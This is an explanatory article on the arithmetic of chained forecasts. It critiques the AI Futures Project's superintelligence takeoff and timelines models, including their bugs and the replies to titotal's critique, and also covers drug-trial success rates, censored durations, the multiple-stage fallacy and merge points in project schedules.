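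- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each of the three stages, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI help or more computing power. For each milestone, they estimated a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone.

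| Stage | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Published median in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or zero with a 15% chance | 5 and 25 | 0.3 years |
| AI researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years |

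The multipliers are themselves products of guesses. For the coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their estimates of five effects, such as wasting fewer experiments, got 5.8 and rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the AI researcher, which they judged too high. They used 25 instead, based on two calculations from surveys of researchers that gave 26 and 24. In one of those surveys, the separate speedups respondents gave also multiplied to more than their direct estimates of the overall speedup, typically about 14 compared with about 5.

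Multiplying speedups is correct only if each one is the extra gain after all the others have taken effect. Otherwise the product counts overlapping benefits more than once. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this method's failure for the AI researcher suggests their figure of 5 for the coder may also be too high.

The calculation that gave 26 also contains a small error. It assumes that research with a tenth of the computing power would run at 40% of its normal speed, and extrapolates from this to a thirtieth of the computing power. The stated formula, 0.4^(log 30/log 10), equals 0.26, but the forecast uses 0.22. Correcting it would raise the result by about a tenth.

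### From human-only years to calendar time

The multiplier rises during each stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland made it grow exponentially with the share of the work completed, so in the second stage it starts at 25, reaches 79 at the halfway point and ends at 250. Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces gives

calendar time = (W/m₀) × (1 − m₀/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

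where W is the human-only time and m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers at the start and end of the stage. For the second stage this is 19/25 × (1 − 1/10)/ln 10, or about 0.30 years. The third stage comes to 0.16 years. The first comes to 0.34 years, using the median of 3.4 human-only years that results from including the 15% chance of zero. All three agree with the published medians.

Dividing by the average multiplier underestimates the time the second stage of the takeoff takes, because the first half of the work takes 76% of the calendar time. The average of 25 and 250 is 137.5, which gives 19/137.5, or about 0.14 years. Similarly, someone who drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 90 km/h averages 45 km/h, not 60, because the slow half takes three times as long.

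The result depends heavily on the path the multiplier takes between its two end values.

| How the multiplier goes from 25 to 250 | Calendar time for 19 years of work |
|---|---|
| Stays at 25 until the stage ends | 0.76 years |
| Grows exponentially with the work completed | 0.30 years |
| Grows exponentially with calendar time | 0.19 years |
| Grows linearly with calendar time | 0.14 years |
| Jumps to 250 at the start | 0.08 years |

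Dividing by the average is correct only in the fourth case. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their multiplier as interpolated "over time", which sounds like the third case, but their published 0.3 years matches the second. Anyone reusing a model like this should first reproduce one published number to find out which version the code contains.

The published 80% interval for the second stage's calendar time is 0.04 to 56 years, and the upper end is probably a misprint. The formula gives the same lower end, but at the upper end it converts 380 years of work to 5.9 years of calendar time. The forecast's summary also gives 2034 as the 90th percentile for reaching the superintelligent researcher. That date could not be earlier than 2083 if the second stage alone had a 10% chance of taking more than 56 years.

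Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the second stage. Their median was 11.5 years of human-only work, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but their median calendar time was a full year. Dividing one median by the other suggests an overall speedup of roughly 12 times, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 64. The two groups disagreed much more about how much AI would speed up the work than about how much work there was.

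### Adding the three stages

The published stage medians add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.76 years, or about 9 months. Adding that to the assumed start in March 2027 gives December 2027. The simulated median is April 2028, 13 months after the start. As with other skewed durations, adding the medians gives a date that is too early.

Most of the error comes from the third and last stage. After the first two stages, the medians add up to 7 months, and the simulated median is 8. The third stage has a median of only 2 months but adds 5 months to the simulated median. Its 80% interval runs from about four days to more than a century, so a takeoff that has been fast until then can still stall.

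The AI 2027 scenario also has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, but this is a coincidence. Lifland told AXRP that changing the scenario's dates took so much work that the team made few changes, and that the takeoff forecast mainly informed the spacing of the milestones.

### How one guess determines two stages

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 19 years from another estimate: the time humans would need to improve AI from the level of the company's median researcher to that of a superhuman AI researcher. Their median for this was 5 years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25. The derivation takes four steps:

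1. Assume that it takes 10 years' worth of research to reach the median researcher's level.
2. Five more years bring the total to 15, which is 1.5 times as much.
3. Assume that each doubling of total research improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The next gap is twice as large in ratio terms, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over, or 2.25.
4. The new total is 15 × 2.25 = 33.75 years, and 18.75 of those are new work.

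If the first gap takes x years, the second takes (10 + x) × [((10 + x)/10)² − 1] years. For first gaps of 1, 5 and 25 years, the second gap is 2.3, 19 and about 390 years. The published 90th percentile is 380 years, close enough to 390 that random sampling could explain the difference.

Each percentile can be converted separately here because the formula always increases with x. Every x below 5 gives a result below 18.75 and every x above 5 gives a larger one, so the median of x converts to the median of the result. The same argument applies to converting to calendar time, as long as the multipliers are fixed. It does not justify adding the percentiles of several stages, because a run with a median first stage can have a second stage of any length.

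Unlike quantiles, means can be added across stages. But they can't be put through a curved function, whereas quantiles can if the function is increasing. The mean of x is 11 years, which the formula turns into 72, but the mean of the second stage's human-only time is about 1,700 years. The gap arises because the formula contains the cube of x, so a few very large values dominate the mean. A chain that involves both adding times and putting them through a curved function therefore needs simulation.

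The result for the third stage depends on two uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the stage in jumps the size of the second stage, with a median of 1.5 jumps and an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Entering the medians of both inputs gives 33.75 × (2.25^1.5 − 1), or 80 years, but the simulated median is 95 years.

The formula also magnifies any error in the 5-year guess. The guess implies a rate of return on research, which is the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time total research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies a rate of about 4. They also worked through a 10-year case, which implies a rate of 2.3, close to the 2 that Davidson preferred in 2022. By 2025, according to their forecast, Davidson had lowered it to 1.2. The table applies the same formulas to all three rates.

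| Return on research | First gap (x) | Second stage, human-only | Second stage, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 years | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2.3 | 10 years | 60 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.2 | 28 years | about 520 years | about 8 years |

Whether the second stage takes four months or eight years therefore depends mostly on this number. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power newer software needs to match older results. In their view, this undervalues software that can do things the older methods could not do with any amount of computing power. The objection is reasonable, but such gains are hard to measure, and AI Futures later called its own estimate of the rate crude.

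### The lognormal that replaced a mixture

The estimate for the first stage began as four scenarios. In the first, which has a 15% chance, the superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. The second has a 25% chance and requires new training tasks but no more computing power, with a median of 2 years and an 80% interval of 1 to 4 years. The third requires much more expensive training, and the fourth requires a scientific advance. Each of these two has a 30% chance, a median of about 5 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 15 years.

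Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the last three scenarios with one lognormal, with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. Combining the scenarios directly gives nearly the same median and 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is about 13 years. Ten years is too low because the two slow scenarios have about 70% of the weight, and each has a 10% chance of exceeding 15 years. A later passage of the forecast instead gives the 90th percentile as 20 years.

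Using the original scenarios would raise the 90th percentile of the first stage's calendar time from 0.95 to about 1.2 years. That would hardly affect the date of superintelligence, because the later stages have far longer tails. In the simulation, the first stage's human-only time has a correlation of 0.8 with x, so a slow first stage usually comes with slow later ones.

### Why fixed multipliers matter

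Every run of the simulation used the same multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the limitations they had no time to fix. Using the same multipliers in every run makes the forecast too narrow and its average takeoff too short.

Suppose a stage needs 10 years of human-only work and the multiplier is equally likely to be 5 or 25 throughout. The stage takes either 2 years or 0.4 years, so the mean is 1.2 years. Dividing 10 by the average multiplier of 15 gives only 0.67 years. Compared with a multiplier of 15, the low multiplier adds more time than the high one saves, so the mean time is always longer when the multiplier is uncertain than when it is fixed at its average.

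Uncertainty about the multiplier can raise a stage's mean duration without changing its median. One of the survey-based calculations gave the AI researcher's multiplier a 90% interval from 5 to 112. If the starting multiplier is lognormal with a median of 25 and that spread, and still rises tenfold during the stage, 19 years of work takes a median of 0.30 years but a mean of 0.46. About one run in twenty takes more than 1.4 years.

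Drawing the multiplier and the amount of work independently may still underestimate how long a stage takes, because AI may help less when the problem is hard. Suppose a stage needs either 4 years of work at a multiplier of 25 or 40 years at a multiplier of 5, with equal chances. The mean is about 4.1 years. If the simulation draws these amounts and multipliers independently, the mean falls to 2.6 years. Dividing the average amount of work by the average multiplier gives 1.5 years.

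### The companion forecast for the superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of their two models extends the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of coding task (measured by how long it takes humans) that AI can complete with a given reliability. The other starts from when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between doing well on those tasks and doing the real job.

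The gaps include handling large codebases, working without feedback and lowering costs. Each gap ends at a strictly harder milestone than the one before, so the gaps occur in sequence and their lengths can be added. Lifland and Jurkovic measured them in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's medians for six of the seven gaps add up to 24.5 months, while the means of the same distributions add up to about 68. The simulation draws positively correlated lengths for all the gaps and adds them within each run, so it avoids the error of adding medians.

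The model then converts the total into calendar time. In Lifland's version, the progress multiplier rises from about 1.1 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder milestone. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the model counts as half of AI progress in 2024. The other half comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up in the model. A multiplier of 8.5 therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

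### titotal's objections and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of both models. Three of its objections concern the arithmetic of the chain, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers each of them.

The first problem came from running the model backwards. Under the published code, the multiplier fell below 1 in the recent past, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. If the superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away, roughly the median in the time-horizon model, the multiplier crosses 1 about three months before the starting date. It is about 0.5 at two years' worth of progress before the start.

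The authors agreed that the code had a bug. It applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, but Lifland had meant only the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06.

In a simplified calculation with 60 months of progress to cover, half of it unaffected by the multiplier, the coded version takes 31 months and the intended version takes 39. Fixing the bug in the time-horizon model reportedly moves its median about 9 months later. The choice between the two methods makes almost no difference in the takeoff forecast, because the multiplier starts at 5, where subtracting 1 matters much less.

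titotal's second objection concerned the runs in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In these runs, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the following ones take 4.05, 3.65 and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. Time horizons therefore become infinite after 45 months wherever they start. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and before any speedup from AI research, reaching a horizon of 10 working years takes 37 months. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, it takes 45.

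The forecasters replied that the starting horizon should not be changed alone. They argued that the speed of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much lower starting point should come with a much longer first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast remains very sensitive to the 10% figure, which rests on judgement. If the doublings did not shorten, reaching the same 10-year horizon would take 73 months.

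The third objection was that the stages of the RE-Bench model are inconsistent with each other, and the authors also conceded problems there. The stage after RE-Bench requires a time horizon and a doubling time for a future date. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated both directly, with a median doubling time of about 3 months, compared with 4.5 months in March 2025. They shortened it partly because the trend might have accelerated by then. But the simulation used the same estimate in runs that assumed a steady exponential trend, in which the doubling time never changes. In a consistent chain, each stage starts from the conditions that the previous stage produced in the same run.

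### Diminishing returns and other corrections

Lifland had already changed the timelines models in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. The original models treated each further software improvement as equally hard, so if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever.

Suppose instead that total research doubles every year because the field keeps growing, and that each doubling of the total doubles the efficiency of AI software. Humans alone would achieve three doublings in three years. If AI permanently doubles everyone's output from the start, total research after three years is 15 times its starting level instead of 8. That is 3.9 doublings, while the original method would give 6. A permanent twofold speedup adds at most one extra doubling, however long it lasts.

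| Correction | Effect on the median date of the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 13 months later in the time-horizon model, 8 months later in the RE-Bench model |
| All the changes of May 2025 | 18 months later in the time-horizon model, 15 months later in the RE-Bench model |
| Interpolation bug, reported in December 2025 | about 9 months later in the time-horizon model |

The corrections moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project rejects titotal's judgment that the model was bad, arguing that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. But fixing the errors moved the median by more than two years, which is larger than the difference between many competing forecasts and a good reason to run a model backwards before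 publishing it.

With every input at its median, the old time-horizon model reached the superhuman coder milestone in January 2027. Its replacement, the December 2025 model from AI Futures, reaches it in December 2031. About two years of the difference come from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, which includes the correction for diminishing returns and a less optimistic path for the multiplier. The interpolation bug accounts for only half of the change in that path. Updated input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power used for experiments as an input to research each add about a year.

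The new model also has a slower median takeoff, although it gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. It makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely because computing power keeps growing. The old forecast held computing power fixed, which allowed a stage to need a million years of human work.

### Training time and today's speedups

The takeoff forecast divided all the work in a stage by the multiplier, but some steps take a fixed time. Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered a related objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never be more than 10 times as fast. They replied that AI could also choose better experiments and so make more progress with each one. That is a good answer for a task that recurs with every experiment, but choosing better experiments does not remove a wait that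 every new system must go through, such as training.

In its second-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its model had until recently left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. The model now simulates the leading system's training run, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

A fixed delay mainly affects fast takeoffs because it makes up more of their total length. Suppose the last stage of the 2025 forecast needed one month of training that AI could not shorten. The stage's 10th percentile would rise from about four days to more than a month, but a run in which the stage takes ten years would hardly change.

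The same update fixed a case of double counting. The model calculates how much AI improves per unit of growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. It had estimated the current growth of effective compute as if humans were doing all the research, although AI was already helping. Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 units a year, 0.2 of which comes from AI's help. The correct ratio is 2.5 doublings per unit. Leaving out AI's help gives a ratio of 3, and applying that to the actual growth of 1.2 units predicts 3.6 doublings a year, 20% too many.

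The update also adds a simpler forecast of when AI will automate coding, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the excess speedup (the speedup minus 1) grows exponentially, as Lifland had intended in 2025. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speedup is currently 2, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that the speedup will be 20 when coding is automated. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

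Extrapolating the whole speedup multiplier at its current growth rate would give 33 months, which is too late. The 2026 calculation fixes today's multiplier and growth rate, so assuming that the whole multiplier grows exponentially makes later growth too slow. The same assumption made the 2025 forecast too early, because that model fixed the multiplier at both ends and exponential growth made it too high in between.

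## Stages that can fail: drug pipelines and multi-step probability arguments

Drug companies abandon most of the compounds they test in people, so a forecast for a new drug needs the chance of passing each stage as well as the time the stage takes. In a simulated AI takeoff, by contrast, every stage eventually finishes, though it can take a century.

Under the chain rule, a forecaster multiplies together each stage's chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded, whether or not the stages affect one another. The usual mistake is to use a stage's success rate for candidates in general instead of its rate for candidates that have passed the earlier stages.

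Suppose half of all candidates are good and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and pass each stage 10% of the time, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Good candidates pass all three stages 72.9% of the time and poor ones 0.1% of the time, so the average is 36.5%. Cubing the average candidate's 50% chance of passing a single stage gives only 12.5%. This is too low because candidates that pass a stage are more likely to be good. After the first stage, 90% of the survivors are good, and their average chance of passing the second is 82%. For those that reach the third stage, the average chance is 89%. Multiplying 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives the correct 36.5%.

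A deadline has the opposite effect. Each stage of the running example has a 90% chance of taking less than 6 years, but the chance that all three finish within the same 6 years is only 34%, not 0.9³ = 73%, because each later stage has only the time left over from the earlier ones. The correct probabilities to multiply are 90% for the first stage meeting the deadline, 73% for the second given that the first does, and 52% for the third given that both do.

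### Success rates in drug trials

Phase I trials mainly test a drug's safety in a small group of people. Phase II trials test whether it works in patients, and Phase III trials check the result in many more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

The table shows three sets of published rates. Hay and colleagues (2014) followed 4,451 drugs from 835 companies. Thomas and colleagues (2016) covered 7,455 development programmes, and a report from the industry group BIO covered 9,704. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) lists the rates from the two older studies, and *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives the BIO figures.

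| Data | Phase I to II | Phase II to III | Phase III to approval | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues, 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| Thomas and colleagues, 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| BIO, 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 52.4% | 7.9% |

Most of the decline came in Phase I. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* gives a later overall figure of 6.7%.

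These rates are already conditional, because only drugs that passed Phase I enter Phase II. Multiplying them is therefore valid for an average candidate, but the result can be badly wrong for a particular kind of drug. In the data that Wong and colleagues used, cancer drugs made up 42% of the development paths in Phase I but only 16% of those in Phase III, partly because so many had failed by then. The overall Phase III success rate of 59.0% therefore mostly reflects other drugs, and the rate for cancer drugs was only 35.5%. From Phase I to approval, the success rate was 3.4% for cancer drugs and 20.9% for all others.

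### Why two ways of counting disagree

Wong and colleagues analysed trials from 2000 to 2015 and calculated the overall success rate in two ways. The usual "phase-by-phase" method calculates the success rate of each phase from the recorded transitions, then multiplies the three rates. Their "path-by-path" method traces each drug, for each disease, from its first trial to its last. The phase-by-phase method gave 6.9% and the path-by-path 13.8% from the same data.

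The methods differ in how they treat gaps in the records. If a drug has Phase I and Phase III trials on record but no Phase II trial, the path-by-path method assumes that it passed Phase II. The phase-by-phase method ignores that transition. Wong and colleagues consider the path-by-path method more representative when records are missing, but whether it is depends on why they are missing.

Suppose 100 drugs reach the Phase II stage and 40 go on to Phase III. If 12 of those 40 skipped Phase II because their early results were so good, the phase-by-phase method gives 28 successes among 88 drugs, or 32%. The path-by-path method gives the correct 40%. Suppose instead that all 100 drugs had Phase II trials and the database lost 30 of the records at random, 12 for drugs that succeeded and 18 for drugs that failed. The phase-by-phase method then gives 28 successes among 70 drugs, which is the correct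 40%. The path-by-path method adds back the 12 missing successes, because those drugs have Phase III trials, but it can't add back the 18 missing failures, which don't, so it gives 40 successes among 82 drugs, or 49%.

Unfinished programmes cause a different error. Wong and colleagues calculated the overall rate by removing every path still in progress and dividing approvals by the number of paths left. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter Phase I and the true success rates are 60%, 50% and 60%, so that 18% will eventually win approval. Of the 600 that reach Phase II, 200 are still in Phase II trials. Half of the other 400 reach Phase III, where 50 are still in trials and 90 of the remaining 150 win approval. The formula gives 90/(1,000 − 250), or 12% instead of 18%, because it removes 250 drugs that have already passed Phase I and keeps all 400 that failed it. The 13.8% could be too high because of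 the restored successes or too low because of the removed paths.

(Anyone reusing the paper's Phase II rates should check them against the correction, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), *Corrigendum*. A formatting problem in Excel had put wrong numbers in two of the tables.)

Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated success rates without using phase rates. They counted the active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022, and the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for them in the same period. The 14.3% success rate they report is the average of the 18 companies' rates, so Eisai's 38 ingredients count as much as Pfizer's 234. Dividing the 274 approvals by all 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%, which is the better figure for a randomly chosen ingredient.

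Much of the difference from Hay's 10.4% probably comes from what each study counted. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each compound once, however many diseases the company tried it on. Hay and colleagues counted a compound once for each disease, and their rate rises to 15.3% when they include only the lead disease for each compound. Forecasters need a rate per compound to estimate whether a compound will ever reach the market, and a rate per disease to forecast a treatment for one disease.

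Comparing the number of drugs entering trials with the number approved over the same years also assumes that the number of entrants is steady. Suppose 10% of drugs win approval, nine years after entering trials, and the number of entrants grows by 5% a year. Each year's approvals come from a group of entrants about 64% as large as the current one, so the ratio of approvals to entrants is about 6.4%. Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for trials that overlapped the start or end of their study period.

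### Multiplying a new Phase I rate by old later rates

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (2024) examined drugs that companies had discovered with the help of AI. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. Michael Santoro writes in ProMarket (2026) that the consultants assumed the Phase III success rate would stay at its historical level and concluded that the chance of reaching the market would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%.

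Such a projection is correct only if the drugs entering the later phases are as good as those that entered in the past. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains why they may not be. Each decision to continue or stop a drug changes the mix of drugs in the next phase.

Suppose 20 of 100 drug candidates work. With the old method of drug design, 50 candidates pass Phase I, including 18 that work, because companies drop some of the others on early signs of failure. Phase II passes 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, so about 18 of the 50 pass, or 35%. If a new design method raises the number passing Phase I to 85, but only 19 of them work, multiplying 85% by the old 35% predicts that 30 of the 100 candidates will pass Phase II. The actual number is about 22, because the Phase II pass rate has fallen to 26%.

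The Phase II success rate need not fall. If AI makes molecules safer without changing which of them work, the extra drugs that pass Phase I are as likely to work as the rest, and multiplying the success rates is correct. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* supports this reading, since Phase I chiefly tests the properties of the molecule and Phase II tests whether acting on its target helps patients. A less flattering explanation of the high Phase I rate is that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely to begin with, a point *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues.

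The few results so far show no fall in the Phase II success rate, but with 4 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a newer comparison among small biopharma companies. AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of similar programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Roland cautions that this sample is also relatively small and that Phase III has too few results to analyse.

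The size of the Phase I advantage also depends on the baseline. Wong and colleagues' two methods put the ordinary Phase I success rate at 38.8% and 66.4%, so 21 out of 24, or 88%, is either more than double the ordinary rate or about a third above it. The definition of success matters as much. In the same data, 91.4% of Phase I trials were completed, but far fewer programmes moved on to Phase II.

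Forecasters still have nothing to replace the historical Phase III rate with. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, has a decision due in early 2027, and people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Until Phase III results for AI-discovered drugs accumulate, a forecaster can run the projection with several Phase III rates, including some below the historical one.

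### Durations when some stages are unfinished

Wong and colleagues found median trial lengths of 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III. These add up to 8.3 years, but a sum of medians is not generally the median of the total, and each figure covers only a single trial. A development path averaged 1.7 trials in Phase I, 2.0 in Phase II and 2.8 in Phase III, some of which may have overlapped. Adding trial lengths also leaves out the gaps between trials, which grew by 3 months in the latest annual figures from the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

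Failed trials can have different lengths from successful ones. Phase II trials of drugs that stopped there ended 8.1 months earlier than trials of drugs that went on. A forecaster who wants the date of approval, given that the drug succeeds, should use the lengths of successful trials, because including the failures would make the forecast too early.

Records of finished stages are also biased toward short durations, because they leave out the slow stages that are still running. If many copies of the example stage had all begun 4 years ago, about 79% would have finished by now. Among those, the median duration would be 1.6 years and the 90th percentile 3.2 years, compared with true values of 2 and 6 years. The bias is largest in the upper tail, which is the part that affects a chained forecast most.

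Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, and the standard way to include them is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. For each month after a stage begins, the analyst divides the number of stages that finished in that month by the number still running when the month began. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that such a stage lasts through the month. By the chain rule, multiplying these chances for every month up to a given time gives the probability that a stage lasts longer than that. An unfinished stage that began 3 years ago counts for its first 3 years and then drops out of the calculation.

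Someone forecasting whether the event will ever happen has to keep abandoned stages in the denominator as permanent failures. Suppose that of 100 stages, teams abandon 50 after one year and finish the other 50 after two. If the analyst treats the abandoned stages as censored, the estimated share finished within two years is 100% instead of the true 50%, because all 50 stages that were still running finished by then.

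The same applies to success rates. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* followed up 113 early trials of drug combinations. Only 2 of the combinations, or 1.8%, had been approved when the researchers collected their data. Allowing for those still in development, they estimated that 12.4% would eventually be approved (95% confidence interval 0% to 25.5%). Wong and colleagues' success rate for 2015 looked too high instead, because they recorded a failure only after a set period without a further trial and so missed recent failures.

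### A chain that may never finish

Suppose each stage of the running example has a 10% chance of never finishing, even if the earlier stages did. The whole chain finishes with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and fails 27% of the time. If success has no bearing on how long the stages take, then

P(finished by t) = 0.729 × F(t)

where F is the CDF of the original chain. The median is the time at which F reaches 0.5/0.729, or 69%. That is about 9.7 years, compared with 7.4 years without failure. The 70th percentile is about 20 years, and the 90th percentile does not exist, because the CDF never rises above 72.9%.

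In a simulation, the forecaster draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each stage and marks the run as "never" if any of them is below 0.1. Those runs have to stay in the results, ranked after all the others. Deleting them brings the median back to 7.4 years, which is the median time for only the runs in which every stage succeeds.

Correlation between failures matters, as correlation between durations does. If every failure has the same cause, so that the stages all fail together or not at all, the chain fails only 10% of the time and its median is about 8.0 years. A 10% failure rate per stage therefore implies an overall failure rate between 10% and 27%, depending on how much the causes overlap.

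A long wait is also evidence that the chain is stuck. If nobody can observe whether it is stuck, the chance that it will never finish rises from 27% at the start to about 56% if it is still unfinished after 10 years, and about 91% after 20.

### Arguments that multiply many steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied the chain rule to artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed necessary steps in software, hardware and politics, gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. The estimate is more than three years old, but many arguments about AI have the same structure.

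The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical mistake in such arguments the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee, and put the chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Six equal chances that multiply to 2% are about 52% each, so each estimate can look reasonable on its own. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky bases his case on three criticisms of how people arrive at such numbers.

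The main charge, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), is that forecasters multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later primaries as they looked in August 2015. If Trump had survived until March, that would have shown that Silver's model of the race was mistaken, and Trump's later chances would have been much better. The same reasoning applies to the good and poor drug candidates. The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose ten steps each have an 80% chance if AI progress is generally easy and a 36% chance if it is generally hard, and the two cases are equally likely. Using the average of 58% for every step gives 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%. The correct probability is about 5.4%, more than ten times as high.

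Yudkowsky also objects that some of the listed steps may be avoidable. If a step has a 50% chance of success, and another route would work 40% of the time when the first one fails, the chance of getting past that step is 70%. With three such steps, the chance of getting past all of them rises from 12.5% to 34%.

His remaining charge is that people are reluctant to state high probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, returns to Trump in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market price, a forecaster might have thought 90% overconfident. The table shows how much this caution lowers the final probability in a ten-step argument.

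| Chance at each of ten steps | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional. The author was 75% confident that the post's claims, including this one, were largely correct.

In defence of low estimates, long conjunctions really are unlikely, and people tend to overlook this. In experiments on the conjunction fallacy, participants often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts. Drug development shows that middling chances can be accurate. In the BIO data, no phase had a success rate above about 52%, and only 7.9% of programmes won approval. Raising each rate to 80% to avoid an estimate that is too low would make that forecast worse. But those rates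 come from counting drugs that had passed the earlier phases, so they are conditional whether or not the analyst thought about it. No such data exist for the chance that enough chips will be built once cheap AI software exists. A forecaster has to imagine that world, and can easily imagine the present one instead.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that each of their estimates is conditional on the earlier steps, so they did not make the main mistake in its simplest form. Their result also does not depend on one pessimistic number, since making the 16% step certain would raise the total only to 2.5%. A critic has to show that many of the estimates are too low, and a shared cause could make them so. If the software steps succeeded early, for example, investors would probably put far more money into hardware, and more years would remain before 2043. Whether 0.4% is too low depends on how fully the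 later estimates accounted for that possibility.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an event can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many steps deflates it. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true chance of each is 5%, the total is 40%. If each has a 10% chance but all ten depend on the same breakthrough, so that they work or fail together, the total is only 10%.

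## Parallel work and merge points in project schedules

The stages of the running example follow one another, but in many projects several stages run at the same time and the next milestone needs all of them. For example, a rocket cannot launch until the engine, the guidance system and the launch pad are all ready. This kind of milestone is called a merge point, and the project reaches it when the slowest branch finishes. A forecast for a merge point should therefore use the maximum of the branches' durations instead of their sum.

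If the branches are independent, the chance that all of them finish by a given date is the product of their separate chances. Two branches that each have a 50% chance of meeting a date both meet it 25% of the time. Four such branches all meet the date 6% of the time. For four branches to have an even chance of all reaching the merge point on time, each needs an 84% chance.

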